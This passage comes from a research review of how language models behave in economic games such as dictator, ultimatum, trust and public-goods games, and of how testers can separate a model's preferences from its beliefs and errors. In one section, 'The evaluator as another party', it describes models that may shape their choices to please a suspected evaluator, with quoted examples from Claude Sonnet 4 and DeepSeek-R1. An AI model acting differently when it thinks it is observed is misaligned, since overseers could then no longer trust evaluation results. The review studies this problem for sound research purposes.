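| GPT-4.1 | 5% | 0.371 | Reinforcement learning |
| GPT-4.1, predicting first | 47% | 0.556 | Influence play |
| DeepSeek | 1% | 0.359 | Reinforcement learning |
| DeepSeek, predicting first | 40% | 0.502 | Fictitious play |
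| Gemini, predicting first | 23% | 0.448 | Influence play |

An observer might call GPT-4.1 lazy after seeing it play without the extra prompt, and fairly hard-working after seeing it play with the prompt. The payoffs and the employer's method were the same in both cases. This employer easily catches a model that almost always shirks, so even a model whose only goal is points should work more often.

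The higher payoffs do not show that the models' beliefs had become accurate. GPT-4.1 predicted the employer's choices better than chance, but DeepSeek did no better than chance and Gemini did worse. Groups that switched more often between working and shirking tended to earn more, so less predictable play may explain part of the improvement.

The best-fitting strategy can also describe a model's behaviour poorly. When Sohail and colleagues simulated the reinforcement learner they had fitted to DeepSeek, it chose to work in 66% of rounds, whereas DeepSeek did so in 1%. Influence play reproduced people's behaviour well. It also reproduced GPT-5's payoff and amount of work, but underestimated how often GPT-5 switched.

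The second game was rock-paper-scissors against level-0, level-1 and level-2 opponents. People played 40 rounds against each opponent, while each model agent played 40 rounds against only one. Players gained one point for a win and lost one for a loss. GPT-5's average score rose by about 0.06 points per round for each additional level of opponent, while people's fell by 0.03 and DeepSeek's by 0.23. Asking DeepSeek to predict first reduced its decline to 0.12.

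Altruism is unlikely to explain these differences because each player's gain is the other's loss, as in Nyarko and Schotter's game, so they reflect how well the players predicted their opponents. The differences do not show that GPT-5 would beat people under equal conditions, because the models' prompts listed the last ten rounds, while people had no such list and had three seconds to choose.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) also used rock-paper-scissors, with 15 scripted opponents and 300-round games. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 found the patterns in the simpler opponents' play sooner than people did. GPT OSS 120B, a smaller open-weight model, won less often as its games went on.

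To describe how each player learned, the researchers searched for simple programs that predicted its moves, using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and revises programs. The program for people tracked only how often the opponent had made each move. The programs for the Gemini models tracked which move tended to follow which, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept an even larger table. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues treat these programs as hypotheses about the players, not as descriptions of their internal workings. But if the differences are real, an analyst who assumes that language models learn about opponents the way people do may misjudge a model's beliefs and mistake that error for a difference in values.

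### Describing an opponent or showing its past play

A tester who wants a model to hold a particular belief about its opponent can describe the opponent or provide a record of the opponent's behaviour. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) compared the two methods in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*.

The researchers first had to deal with the fact that a player's choices in many games do not reveal how deeply it reasons. Suppose two players each claim part of a pool of 10 units and get nothing if their claims add up to more than 10. If a level-0 player claims 7, a level-1 player claims the remaining 3. A level-2 player expects a claim of 3 and therefore claims 7, just as the level-0 player did. The level-1 player claims 3 because it expects the other player to take the rest, not because it is modest.

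Zhang and Sarkar therefore built four games in which each level, up to at least level 9, leads to a different action. In one, players ask for between 50 and 70 points and receive what they ask for, plus a bonus of 24 for asking for exactly 2 less than the opponent. A level-0 player asks for 70, and each higher level asks for 2 less. Another was an all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid but only the highest bidder wins the prize. The other two were a version of the Nash demand game, in which two players demand shares of 20 units, and a five-player game in which each player responds to two neighbours.

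Four models faced opponents from level 0 to level 9. The models either read a description of the opponent's depth of reasoning or could look up 30 of its past actions. An answer counted as correct if the model played exactly one level above its opponent. The table gives the range of accuracy across the four models.

| Game | Opponent described | Opponent's past play available |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for 50 to 70 points | 49–91% | 81–91% |
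| All-pay auction | 54–93% | 10–18% |
| Nash demand game | 49–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Five-player game | 41–87% | 55–66% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 has the lowest score for every game in the middle column. It calculated the individual best responses correctly but usually stopped one level too early against more sophisticated opponents. The low scores in the last column are harder to excuse, because these opponents played precisely enough for their past actions to reveal their level. Accuracy fell with noisier opponents.

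These results matter most in the Nash demand game, where players' demands seem to show their views on fairness. If the demands add up to 20 or less, both players get what they ask for. If they add up to more, the player with the lower demand gets 80% of it and the other gets nothing. A selfish player who expects a demand of 20 asks for 19, and one who expects 19 asks for 18. One who expects 11 asks for 9, which leaves the opponent the larger share. A low demand can therefore come from selfishness combined with many steps of reasoning. An evaluator who gives a model the opponent's record and assumes that the model has drawn the right conclusion from it could easily mistake a low demand for generosity.

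### Changes over repeated rounds

Opponents can also change during a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested whether models revise their level of reasoning as they play. Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters played ten rounds of the four-player public-goods game described earlier.

People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens per round in the data that Teo used for comparison, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every size. Yet when Teo told the largest model what the others contributed on average, it gave between 0.47 and 0.70 tokens more for each extra token they gave, roughly as human conditional cooperators do. Teo concluded that the models can respond to others but stay at one level of reasoning throughout a game.

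Flat contributions are weak evidence for that conclusion, because each group consisted of agents with the same model and settings. Suppose every member contributes 6 tokens plus half of what the others gave on average. If all start at 12, they will stay at 12 even though each is responding to the others. Human groups usually include some people who contribute little, and the others respond to them. A scripted group whose contributions fell over time would be a more direct test.

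Teo also varied what the models were told about the length of the game. The largest instruction-tuned model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end. But even when the prompt identified the last round, the model almost always kept contributing. Teo took this as a failure to reason backwards from the end of the game, but altruism could also explain it. A player who contributes a token in the last round loses 0.6 and gives the other three players 1.2 between them, so anyone who values a unit for others at more than half a unit for themselves will contribute. Larger models in other studies do defect in the last round.

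The results of *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) are similarly ambiguous. The study compared games against a fixed partner with games in which partners changed. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with fixed partners but only 28.5% of the time with changing ones, as would be expected if they cooperated partly to earn future cooperation. Most of the language models did not show this pattern, and Qwen always cooperated in both conditions. Qwen may have been unconditionally kind, or it may not have recognized that changing partners mattered strategically.

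### Playing against a copy

If models expect different things from different opponents, telling a model that it faces itself might change how it plays. Long and Teplica (2025) tested this in *The AI in the Mirror* with a 20-round public-goods game. In the two-player version, each player received 10 points per round and could contribute any number of them. The total contribution was multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally between the players. In the prompt, Long and Teplica referred to the opponent either as "another AI agent" or by the model's own name. They also told the model to pursue the common good or its own payoff, or gave neither instruction.

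In the first experiment, telling a model that it was playing against itself changed average contributions by up to about 4 points out of 10. Except for Llama 4 Maverick, models instructed to pursue the common good generally contributed less when they thought they were playing against themselves, and models instructed to be selfish contributed more.

A second experiment reworded the prompts, stopped reminding the models each round who their opponent was, and no longer asked for their reasoning. The effects were mostly smaller. When both players had selfish instructions, telling GPT-4o that it was playing against itself raised its contribution by 3.0 points in the first experiment but made almost no difference in the second. Only five or six of the nine combinations of instructions in these experiments gave statistically significant results.

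In both experiments, the actual opponent was a different model from the one named. A third experiment put four real copies of each model together. When told to pursue the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it knew it was playing copies of itself, the opposite of its response in the first experiment.

Long and Teplica are uncertain why the name mattered, though they suspect it changed what the models assumed about their opponent's abilities. A model may expect a copy to be better than a stranger at reciprocating or at exploiting its opponent. It may care more about a copy's payoff than about a stranger's. It may also reason that a copy will make the same choice, in which case contributing everything earns each of them 16 points per round instead of 10. The contributions alone don't show which explanation is correct.

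### What an opponent label changes

The same difficulty applies to labels such as "human", "AI" and "customer". Suppose that in the joint project from earlier sections, a model joins 90% of the time with an AI but only 45% with a human. An agent with a precision of 1 would join at these rates if *p*(1 + *a*) were 0.9 with the AI and 0.6 with the human.

| Explanation | Facing an AI | Facing a human |
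|---|---|---|
| The label changes the model's belief | *p* = 0.9, *a* = 0 | *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0 |
| The label changes how much the model cares | *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.5 | *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0 |

Changing the label shows that the model is sensitive to its opponent, but not which of these explanations is right. The guessing game avoids most of this problem because generosity plays little role in it, unlike in public-goods and trust games.

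Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) show in *Social Priors* that belief and concern can change together. They trained copies of the open-weight model Qwen3-32B on synthetic documents about why people use AI assistants. One version learned that most users want to help others, and another learned that most want to exploit others. Each version played a trust game like Cox's as the first mover, with $10.

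Without any record of the other player's behaviour, the version trained on exploitative users expected less money back and sent less to people and AI users. That fits a change in belief, but other results do not:

- After seeing ten generous exchanges by an AI user, both versions expected about $15 back if they sent the full $10. The version trained on helpful users sent about $8.60, while the other sent only $3.70.
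- The version trained on helpful users also gave AI users more on average when they could return nothing, although results for the other version varied considerably between training runs.
- Outside the trust game, the version trained on exploitative users saw bad intentions in 78% of harmless requests, yet it gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did. Suspicion alone should have made it more cautious about them.

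Kumar and colleagues also had a random device decide how much to return, in place of the other player. The device had the same record as the person, and the other player still kept whatever the device did not return. After ten exploitative exchanges, the version trained on exploitative users sent $0.08 when a person decided but $7.19 when the device did. Concern for the other player's income cannot easily explain this, because that player received the money in both cases. The model may have predicted lower returns from the person than from the device despite their identical records, or it may have responded to intentions, much as reciprocal people do, and withheld money from someone who had chosen to exploit others.

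The pattern was partly different in OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, another open-weight model. The version trained on exploitative users again sent less to an unfamiliar person ($1.10) than the original model ($2.30) or the version trained on helpful users ($3.40). But this time it expected slightly more money back than the version trained on helpful users did. Explaining its lower transfers by pessimism would therefore contradict its stated expectations.

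A tester can reduce the ambiguity by varying the label and the opponent's behaviour separately. For example, the prompt could state in one run that a human joins the project with probability 0.6, and in another that an AI joins with the same probability. If the model believes both statements, any remaining difference in its choices cannot come from different expectations about joining. It could come from greater concern for one party or from different ideas about how to treat humans and AIs. Keeping the label the same and changing only the stated probability would measure how the model's expectations affect its choices.

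### The evaluator as another party

The payoff table in all these experiments omits the person running the test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can cause strategic confounding when the model chooses partly according to how it expects the evaluator to react, for example by approving the model for use or training it further.

Suppose the self-interested proposer from the first section, which keeps all 10 units in a dictator game, now thinks there is a 0.6 probability that an evaluator will penalise anything less than an even split, and that the penalty would be as bad as losing 10 units. Keeping everything is then worth 10 − 6 = 4 and an even split is worth 5, so it gives away half, like the proposer who dislikes being ahead. The recipient still cannot refuse, but the evaluator now plays a role similar to the responder's in an ultimatum game.

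*Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) cites a finding that language models became more generous in ultimatum and dictator games when told that a third party would observe their choices. Fear of rejection cannot explain the change in the dictator game, because the recipient has no power to reject the offer. The models may have been generous in order to make a good impression, or the mention of an observer may have cued norms of fairness.

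A model may also notice an experimenter whom the prompt never presents as an observer. In Long and Teplica's first experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes commented on "the human" who kept restating the rules, writing in one case that the repetition "suggests they want me to reconsider my strategy". Such comments appeared in only a few dozen of 18,000 rounds, but they were part of the reason the researchers stopped restating the rules in their next experiment. The effect of the model's own name was smaller in that experiment, although other changes to the prompts could also explain the difference.

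A suspicion that the opponent is simulated can bias the results in the other direction. The altruistic pessimist in the joint project has *p* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.5, and joins 90% of the time. If it becomes certain that nobody will receive the other party's payoff, its altruism no longer gives it a reason to join. Its advantage from joining falls from 2.2 to −0.2, and it joins only 45% of the time. A tester would conclude that it was selfish, although it might be generous to a real person. If it also regards its own payoffs as fictional, its choices are even weaker evidence of its values.

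A tester can vary whether the prompt mentions an observer, or whether the other party's payoff has real consequences, and keep everything else the same. A change in play would show that the model's view of the test affects its choices. If play stays the same, the result is harder to interpret, because the model may not believe the prompt. A promise that nobody will see its choices is particularly implausible when someone has evidently set up the game to record them.

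## Language-model tests in which the other party cannot respond

The most direct way to prevent strategic confounding is to give a model choices whose outcomes don't depend on anyone else's decision. The dictator game does this, and so do the fifteen tests in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, in which a model allocates tokens to itself, a passive recipient or an environmental charity. If the model understands that nobody can respond, a generous choice cannot be a precaution against rejection. But the results are useful to an evaluator only if they stay the same when irrelevant details of the test change and still apply when another party can respond.

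### The Fehr-Schmidt utility function

Researchers often summarise choices in these tests with a utility function that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999. In the standard form, which *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses, an agent that gets *x* while the other party gets *y* has a utility of

*U* = *x* − *α* max(*y* − *x*, 0) − *β* max(*x* − *y*, 0).

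The parameter *α* measures how much the agent dislikes being behind, and *β* how much it dislikes being ahead. The fair-minded proposer from the first section has a *β* of 0.6.

When this kind of agent divides a pot in the dictator game, each unit it gives away while ahead costs it 1 and narrows the gap by 2. Its utility therefore changes by 2*β* − 1 per unit, so it gives half if *β* is above 0.5 and nothing if *β* is below 0.5. It never deliberately gives more than half, because that would cost it money and put it behind. If the agent makes no mistakes, its choice shows only whether *β* is above or below 0.5 and nothing about *α*.

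### What open-weight models gave away

*What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper by Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), tested ten open-weight models. In the paper's version of the dictator game, Player B can still accept or reject an offer, but Player A keeps the whole pot after a rejection. A selfish Player A should therefore offer nothing, whatever it expects Player B to do.

As a check, they also used a "pie game", in which Player A divides the pot into two accounts and Player B picks one. A selfish Player A should split the pot evenly, since Player B can take the larger account. The eight models that played this game split the pot roughly evenly, but a fair-minded model would do the same.

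Offers in the dictator game differed between models, but they also depended on how the prompt described the model's role. The table shows estimated offers from models that did not have to explain their choice.

| Model | Advising Player A | Playing, described in the first person | Playing, described in the third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 51% | 54% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 54% | 45% |
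| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 16% | 44% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 46% | 45% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 20% | 2% |

Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to keep nearly everything but gave away almost half when it played the game itself. Both choices may reflect stable preferences, if the model tries harder to maximise a user's money than its own. Someone who wants to deploy the model as a purchasing agent would then learn more from its advice than from its own play.

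Some models' explanations suggest that they still took rejection into account. Phi 4 justified an offer of 40% partly on the grounds that "offers around 40-50% are commonly accepted", although a rejection would have left Phi 4 with the whole pot. Gemma 3 offered nothing or almost nothing and wrote, "I'm betting you'll accept something rather than nothing." These explanations may not reveal what caused the choices, but a model that mistakes the dictator game for the better-known ultimatum game will apply its beliefs about responders. The words "offer", "accept" and "reject" make that mistake more likely.

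### Estimating the two parameters

Cook and colleagues fitted the Fehr-Schmidt function to the offers, using the logit rule to allow for errors. They could not fit Gemma 3, because its offers never varied. They swap the letters *α* and *β* and report logarithms. Converted to the standard form, their estimates of *β* run from about 1.5 to 3.7 for every other model except Llama 4 Maverick, at 0.17. Those of *α* run from 1.1 to 3.3. The human averages they cite are between 0.4 and 0.5 for both parameters, and they conclude that most of the models are notably more averse to inequality than people are.

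The offers alone are not enough to establish the size of that difference. With a pot of 1 and a choice precision of *λ*, the log-odds of choosing one offer over another change by *λ*(2*β* − 1) per unit offered below an even split, and by −*λ*(1 + 2*α*) above it. The data therefore determine only two slopes, which cannot fix the three unknowns *α*, *β* and *λ*. Phi 4's estimates correspond to a *β* of 1.48, an *α* of 1.82 and a precision of 3.2. An agent with a *β* of 0.99, an *α* of 0.66 and a precision of 6.4 would have the same probability of making each offer as an agent with Phi 4's estimates.

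The offers still support a weaker conclusion, that models that usually offer about half must have a *β* above 0.5, which is already higher than the human average. The estimates of *α* are less well supported because they depend on how rarely a model gave away more than half by mistake.

Changing the exchange rate between the two players would solve the problem. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a dictator game in which the other player receives $4 for every dollar the model gives up. Each dollar given narrows the gap between them by $5, so the slope while the model is ahead becomes *λ*(5*β* − 1). Raising the gift by a tenth of the pot would increase the log-odds by about 2.0 for an agent with Phi 4's published estimates and by 2.5 for the more precise agent. This solution works only if the models' precision is the same in both games.

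### Changing the frame and the model's internal state

Cook and colleagues also disguised the dictator game as other problems with the same payoffs. In one, a currency trader can sell a position at a discount of *p*, and receives the full market value if the buyer refuses. Offering a discount therefore amounts to giving away part of the pot. Both Llama 4 models offered no discount. In general, offers fell as the situation became more anonymous and less like sharing.

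The models' reasoning suggests that the disguise lowered offers partly by steering the models away from what they had read about dictator games. But the disguise also replaced a fellow player with an institutional buyer. A person who shares a windfall with a stranger may see no reason to give a bank a discount, so the drop in offers does not prove that the original generosity was only a recited answer. The drop does show that one value of *β* cannot describe a model's concern for everyone it deals with.

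In a separate experiment, Cook and colleagues used control vectors to change the models' internal activity directly. They recorded how a model's internal activity differed between prompts describing it as "rationally optimizing" and prompts describing it as "fair and equitable", then added a multiple of that difference as the model played. They built the vectors from the currency problem, but the vectors also shifted offers considerably in the ordinary dictator game, towards zero or towards half depending on the direction in which they were applied. Even Gemma 3 made more equal offers at extreme settings. Giving the models fictional personas had less effect. The choice of persona explained less than 6% of the variation in offers for each of six of the seven models, but about two thirds for Gemma 3.

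### The same models with and without a responder

If a model's preferences stay fixed, the threat of rejection should never make it offer less than it would give in the dictator game, because a smaller offer would give it a split it likes less and the responder would be no more likely to accept. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, tested this with ten models and pots from 20 to 200,000 rupees. The table averages their results over the five pot sizes.

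| Model | Dictator game | Ultimatum game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 34% | 45% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 37% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 46% | 35% |
| GPT-4 | 49% | 22% |
| Kimi K1.5 | 35% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 2% |

Model names here follow the paper, but it lists GPT-5's identifier for GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5's identifier for Claude Opus 4.1.

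Like people, the top five models offered more on average when the responder could refuse. DeepSeek-R1 came closest to the self-interested proposer described in the first section. It gave almost nothing in the dictator game, and in the ultimatum game it reasoned explicitly about how little it could offer without being refused. It also considered the experimenter's purpose, writing in one case that "maybe the experiment is testing whether participants follow the rational advice given".

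The other five models gave more on average when the recipient was powerless. Polachek and colleagues attribute this to a failure to distinguish the two games. The prompts could also have contributed. Both prompts included advice to offer as little as possible, but the ultimatum prompt included a longer argument that a responder who wants money should accept any offer. A model that followed the more persuasive advice would offer less in the ultimatum game. Whatever the cause, no fixed preference combined with sensible beliefs explains these models' offers, so the difference between their offers in the two games does not measure their fear of rejection.

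Subtraction is also risky for the models that behaved as expected. GPT-5.1 gave 34% on average, but its gifts were 46%, 39%, 13%, 27% and 47% as the pot grew. Its offers in the ultimatum game stayed between 42% and 50%. Depending on the pot, an evaluator could attribute either almost all or less than a third of its ultimatum offer to fairness.

### Offers of more than half

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) studied six models using only the ultimatum game. Average offers ranged from 7.5% for GPT-5 mini to 68% for Llama 3.2 3B. Araujo and Uhlig call offers above 50% an "altruistic mode", but the models' explanations focused on avoiding rejection. When advising a person on how to split $10 with an AI, Mistral 7B suggested offering $9 to make a deal as likely as possible.

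Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, an agent that offers more than half must believe that the responder might reject an even split. Llama 3.3 70B offered another AI about 92% of $10, yet said it would accept about 2% itself. Either it expected a responder very unlike itself, or it was more generous than the function allows. When it advised a person facing an AI, it recommended offering only about 7%. The gap between these two offers is in the same direction as Llama 4 Scout's in the dictator game.

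Araujo and Uhlig also estimated how much money the models gave up, and concluded that the models were not trying to maximise their expected payoff. For human responders, they assumed that people accept any offer of at least 25%. A selfish proposer who thought people rejected anything below half would offer half and lose a third of the maximum payoff, even though that offer maximised its expected payoff given its beliefs. GPT-5 mini lost about 60% against humans because many of its offers were below 25%, which the assumed responder would have rejected.

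Both this study and Cook and colleagues' tested Gemma 3 27B. It gave nothing in the dictator game, but in the ultimatum game it offered another AI about half when the stake was $10 and about 5% when it was $10,000. The comparison suggests that its ultimatum offers were mostly strategic, although the prompts differed and Araujo and Uhlig used a compressed version of the model.

### Trust games and assigned preferences

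In *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning*, Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) ran a one-shot trust game with ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard between November 2023 and January 2024. Their results therefore describe models now long out of date. The models sent amounts similar to what people sent, but differed more from people in what they returned, a choice that requires no prediction. So matching people as senders did not mean that the models had the same preferences.

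ChatGPT-4 and Claude exchanged more when the game lasted six rounds, as players who expect future gains should, but Bard did not. In the one-shot experiment, each model played both sides of 30 games within one query, so the sender was in effect predicting its own next answer. *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT* (2025) reports a "collapse" of trust among newer GPT models, which could reflect lower generosity or greater pessimism about repayment. A version like Cox's, in which the receiver cannot return anything, would help distinguish these explanations.

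Researchers can also assign a preference and see how the model acts on it. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, told models to be greedy, fair or selfless in an ultimatum game of up to five rounds. They call these "prosocial beliefs", which this report treats as preferences. They also prompted some models to reason about their own aims, the other player's aims or both, which is known as theory-of-mind prompting.

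Across 2,700 games, the models almost always chose strategies that matched their assigned preference. But greedy and selfless agents ended up with less extreme shares than Yadav and colleagues expected. They expected a greedy proposer, for example, to get at least 70%. They suspect that training on human feedback makes the models' behaviour less extreme. Greedy proposers may also have asked for less to avoid rejection, which a dictator game with the same instructions would test. Theory-of-mind prompts brought play closer to the expected shares than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did, but most of the effects of the reasoning method disappeared when the analysis allowed for similarities between games.

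### Sensitivity to order, wording and method

Removing the opponent does not guarantee a stable measurement. Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026), in *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, gave eight models a standard test with six menus, each offering nine ways to divide points with another person. If *s* and *o* are the average points for oneself and the other, the score is the angle

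arctan((*o* − 50) / (*s* − 50)).

Scores between about −12 and 22 degrees indicate an individualist, and scores from there to about 57 degrees a cooperative person.

Reversing the order of the options lowered scores on average, even though the allocations stayed the same. Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Nano became less generous, while GPT-5.4 became more generous. GPT-5.4 also moved from self-interested to cooperative when the prompt asked it to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own. This shift is weaker evidence of instability than the order effect, because a model's prediction about people can reasonably differ from its own preference.

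Saponara and colleagues found no link between these scores and the models' play in a centipede game, where two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a growing pot or pass. They tested only eight models, and three of those did badly on a comprehension test, so a real link would have been hard to detect. A player may also pass because it expects the other to pass, so differences in beliefs could hide the effect of preferences. When the researchers told the models what their scores were supposed to be, higher scores generally made them pass more, which suggests that the models could act on a stated preference.

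Models' other preferences are also partly coherent and partly unstable. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) reports that models' choices were coherent about economic content, but that features of the test that should not matter caused most of the failures. All the models it tested were averse to risk, which can also make ultimatum offers look generous. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) covers 30 models' choices between short-term and long-term options. When the scenario changed, some models' choices shifted by more than 20 percentage points, while others barely changed.

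Some preferences are more robust. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) describes earlier work by Mazeika and others in which preferences from forced choices between pairs of outcomes held up under rewording, new option labels and translation into seven languages. The paper argues that a model's deployment context can still change these preferences. If so, a tester who varies only the wording may overestimate how well a result carries over to other contexts.

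Forced choices can also make a model appear to have preferences that it does not have. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" to moral dilemmas, and excludes those answers when ranking the models' values. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) treats inconsistent choices as a sign that one model has several preference orderings. If one ordering is generous and another is selfish, an average of the two might not describe either.

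### Preferences that do not work as incentives

A model's stable ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested this with seven models whose rankings predicted their choices well. For a supposed competition, the models wrote essays, grant abstracts and incident reports, and translated text. Each model was told that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. Other language models then judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake.

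| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator against "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, although the models could clearly vary the quality of their work. Preferred outcomes did not motivate them in this setting. However, the promised reward depended on a judge, a sponsor and rival entries, so the result may also reflect what the models believed about them. A model that doubts the sponsor will pay, or thinks extra effort will not affect who wins, has no reason to try harder for an outcome it values. The models did worse work when the promised outcome was harmful, so they did not simply ignore the consequences, but safety training could cause that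 response without any calculation about winning.

Complexity can also make a measurement less reliable when there is no opponent. Cook and colleagues had models choose between accepting a permanent job at a given wage and collecting unemployment benefit while waiting for a better offer. Nearly all the models sometimes accepted a wage below the benefit, which no degree of impatience can justify. Their choices were less consistent than in the dictator game, and the preferences inferred from those choices were more fragile.

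### What the missing opponent would have changed

Even a perfect dictator-game measurement predicts some agents' behaviour in the ultimatum game much better than others'. The first section's fair-minded proposer, with a *β* of 0.6, splits 10 units evenly in both games, however likely it thinks an offer of 2 is to be accepted. If its *β* were 0.3, it would give nothing in the dictator game, showing that it is fairly selfish, but its offer in the ultimatum game would depend on how likely it thought acceptance was. An accepted offer of 2 would be worth 6.2 to it. If it thought the chance of acceptance was 0.9, it would offer 2, because the expected value of 5.58 is more than the 5 from an even split. If it thought the chance was 0.7, it would offer 5.

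A passive recipient also gives the model nothing to reciprocate or punish. In a dictator game, a model that treats everyone well until they try to exploit it may look the same as one that is unconditionally generous. An evaluator needs to distinguish the two to predict how a model will negotiate.

A tester can keep more of the original setting by using a disclosed opponent policy, a rule for the other party's behaviour that the prompt states before the model chooses. In the ultimatum game, the prompt could state that the responder accepts every offer of at least 2 units out of 10. The responder can still refuse lower offers, but if the model believes the prompt, fear that an offer of 2 would be rejected cannot explain why it offers 5.

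## Estimating preferences and decision errors together from language-model play

Even when a prompt states exactly what the other party will do, a language model can look selfish because it plans badly, repeats its last move or slips. Abels and colleagues designed their Preference-Behavior Model, published in October 2026, to estimate such errors and the underlying preferences together. They fitted it to games in which three open-weight models were told their partners' policies.

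### Utility and five kinds of error

The utility function covers the player's own total earnings *X*, the partner's total earnings *Y*, the gap between them and an environmental outcome *E*:

*U* = {*m*[(1 − *s*)*X* + *sY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*} / 10.

The weight *m* applies to earnings, and *s* is the share of that weight that goes to the partner's earnings. A player with *s* = 0 cares only about its own earnings, one with *s* = 0.5 cares equally about both, and one with *s* = 1 cares only about the partner's. If *q* is positive, the player dislikes a gap in earnings, and if *q* is negative, the player likes one. The weight *v* applies to the environment. Dividing by 10, the number of tokens each player receives per round, sets the units.

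Unlike the Fehr-Schmidt function, this one penalizes being ahead and being behind equally. It also has no term for reciprocity, so if a language model rewards a partner for being kind, this will appear in the estimates as something else.

Five further parameters describe how a player turns these preferences into choices.

| Parameter | What it allows for |
|---|---|
| Choice precision, *λ* | The player does not always pick the action with the highest expected utility |
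| Discount factor, *δ* | The player gives later rounds less weight |
| Short planning, *ω* | With this probability, the player considers only the current round |
| Repetition, *b* | The player tends to repeat its last action, or to avoid it if *b* is negative |
| Lapse rate, *ε* | With this probability, the player picks an action completely at random |

The player has eleven actions in each round, so the probability of any one of them is

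(1 − *ε*)[(1 − *ω*)*P*(planning ahead) + *ωP*(current round only)] + *ε*/11.

Each *P* comes from the logit rule, with *b* added to the log-odds of the previous action.

A two-round public-goods game shows why errors and preferences need to be estimated together. Suppose each token a player contributes returns 0.6 to that player and gives the partner 0.8. The player has been told that the partner will copy whatever the player contributed in the previous round. The player loses 0.4 on each token it contributes, but each first-round token also earns it 0.8 when the partner copies it in the second round. A selfish player should therefore contribute everything in the first round and nothing in the second.

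| Player | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, plans ahead | 10 | 0 |
| Selfish, considers only the current round | 0 | 0 |
| Cares equally about both players' earnings | 10 | 10 |

A selfish player that plans well looks generous in the first round. Its choices in the second round reveal its preferences, because there is no later round to plan for.

### Fitting the model

To fit the parameters, Abels and colleagues calculate how probable each observed choice would be under a given combination of preferences and errors. They then multiply these probabilities to get the likelihood of the whole dataset. If one combination gives three observed choices probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, its likelihood is 0.06. Another that gives them 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2 has a likelihood of 0.01, so the observed choices are six times as probable under the first.

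They combine the likelihood with prior probabilities for the parameters and draw many plausible combinations of parameter values from the result. If the data fit both a selfish player and a short-sighted one, the draws include some of each, so the estimate of *s* is uncertain.

The priors favour players that plan ahead and choose consistently. When an unusual preference and an error explain the data equally well, the method therefore tends to infer the preference. This should matter little with plentiful and varied data, but an evaluator with only a few observations could mistake poor planning for selfishness.

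### Why the scale of utility must be fixed

As in Ficici and Pfeffer's negotiation model, choices alone don't show whether the weights are larger or the precision is greater, because doubling *m*, *q* and *v* while halving *λ* leaves every choice probability the same. Abels and colleagues fix the scale of the weights by requiring *m* + |*q*| + *v* = 1.

The choices can reveal the share *s* and the rates at which the player trades one outcome for another. For example, if *s* and *q* are zero, a player with *m* = 1/3 and *v* = 2/3 would give up two tokens of its own for one unit of environmental benefit.

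Fixing the scale affects what the precision *λ* means. If one player cares only about earnings (*m* = 1) and another cares mostly about the environment (*m* = 0.2, *v* = 0.8), a token adds five times as much utility for the first player in a scenario with no environmental stakes. The second player needs five times the precision to choose between payoffs as reliably as the first, so a higher *λ* does not make it more rational.

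### Three social dilemmas with a disclosed partner

Abels and colleagues used three games, each lasting one to five rounds. In each round, both players received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10.

- In the public-goods game, the number was a contribution that cost the contributor something and helped the partner.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, both players risked losing some or all of their remaining tokens if their joint contribution fell below a threshold.
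- In the common-pool resource dilemma, the number was the effort a player put into harvesting a shared stock. Returns fell as total effort rose, and overuse could destroy the stock.

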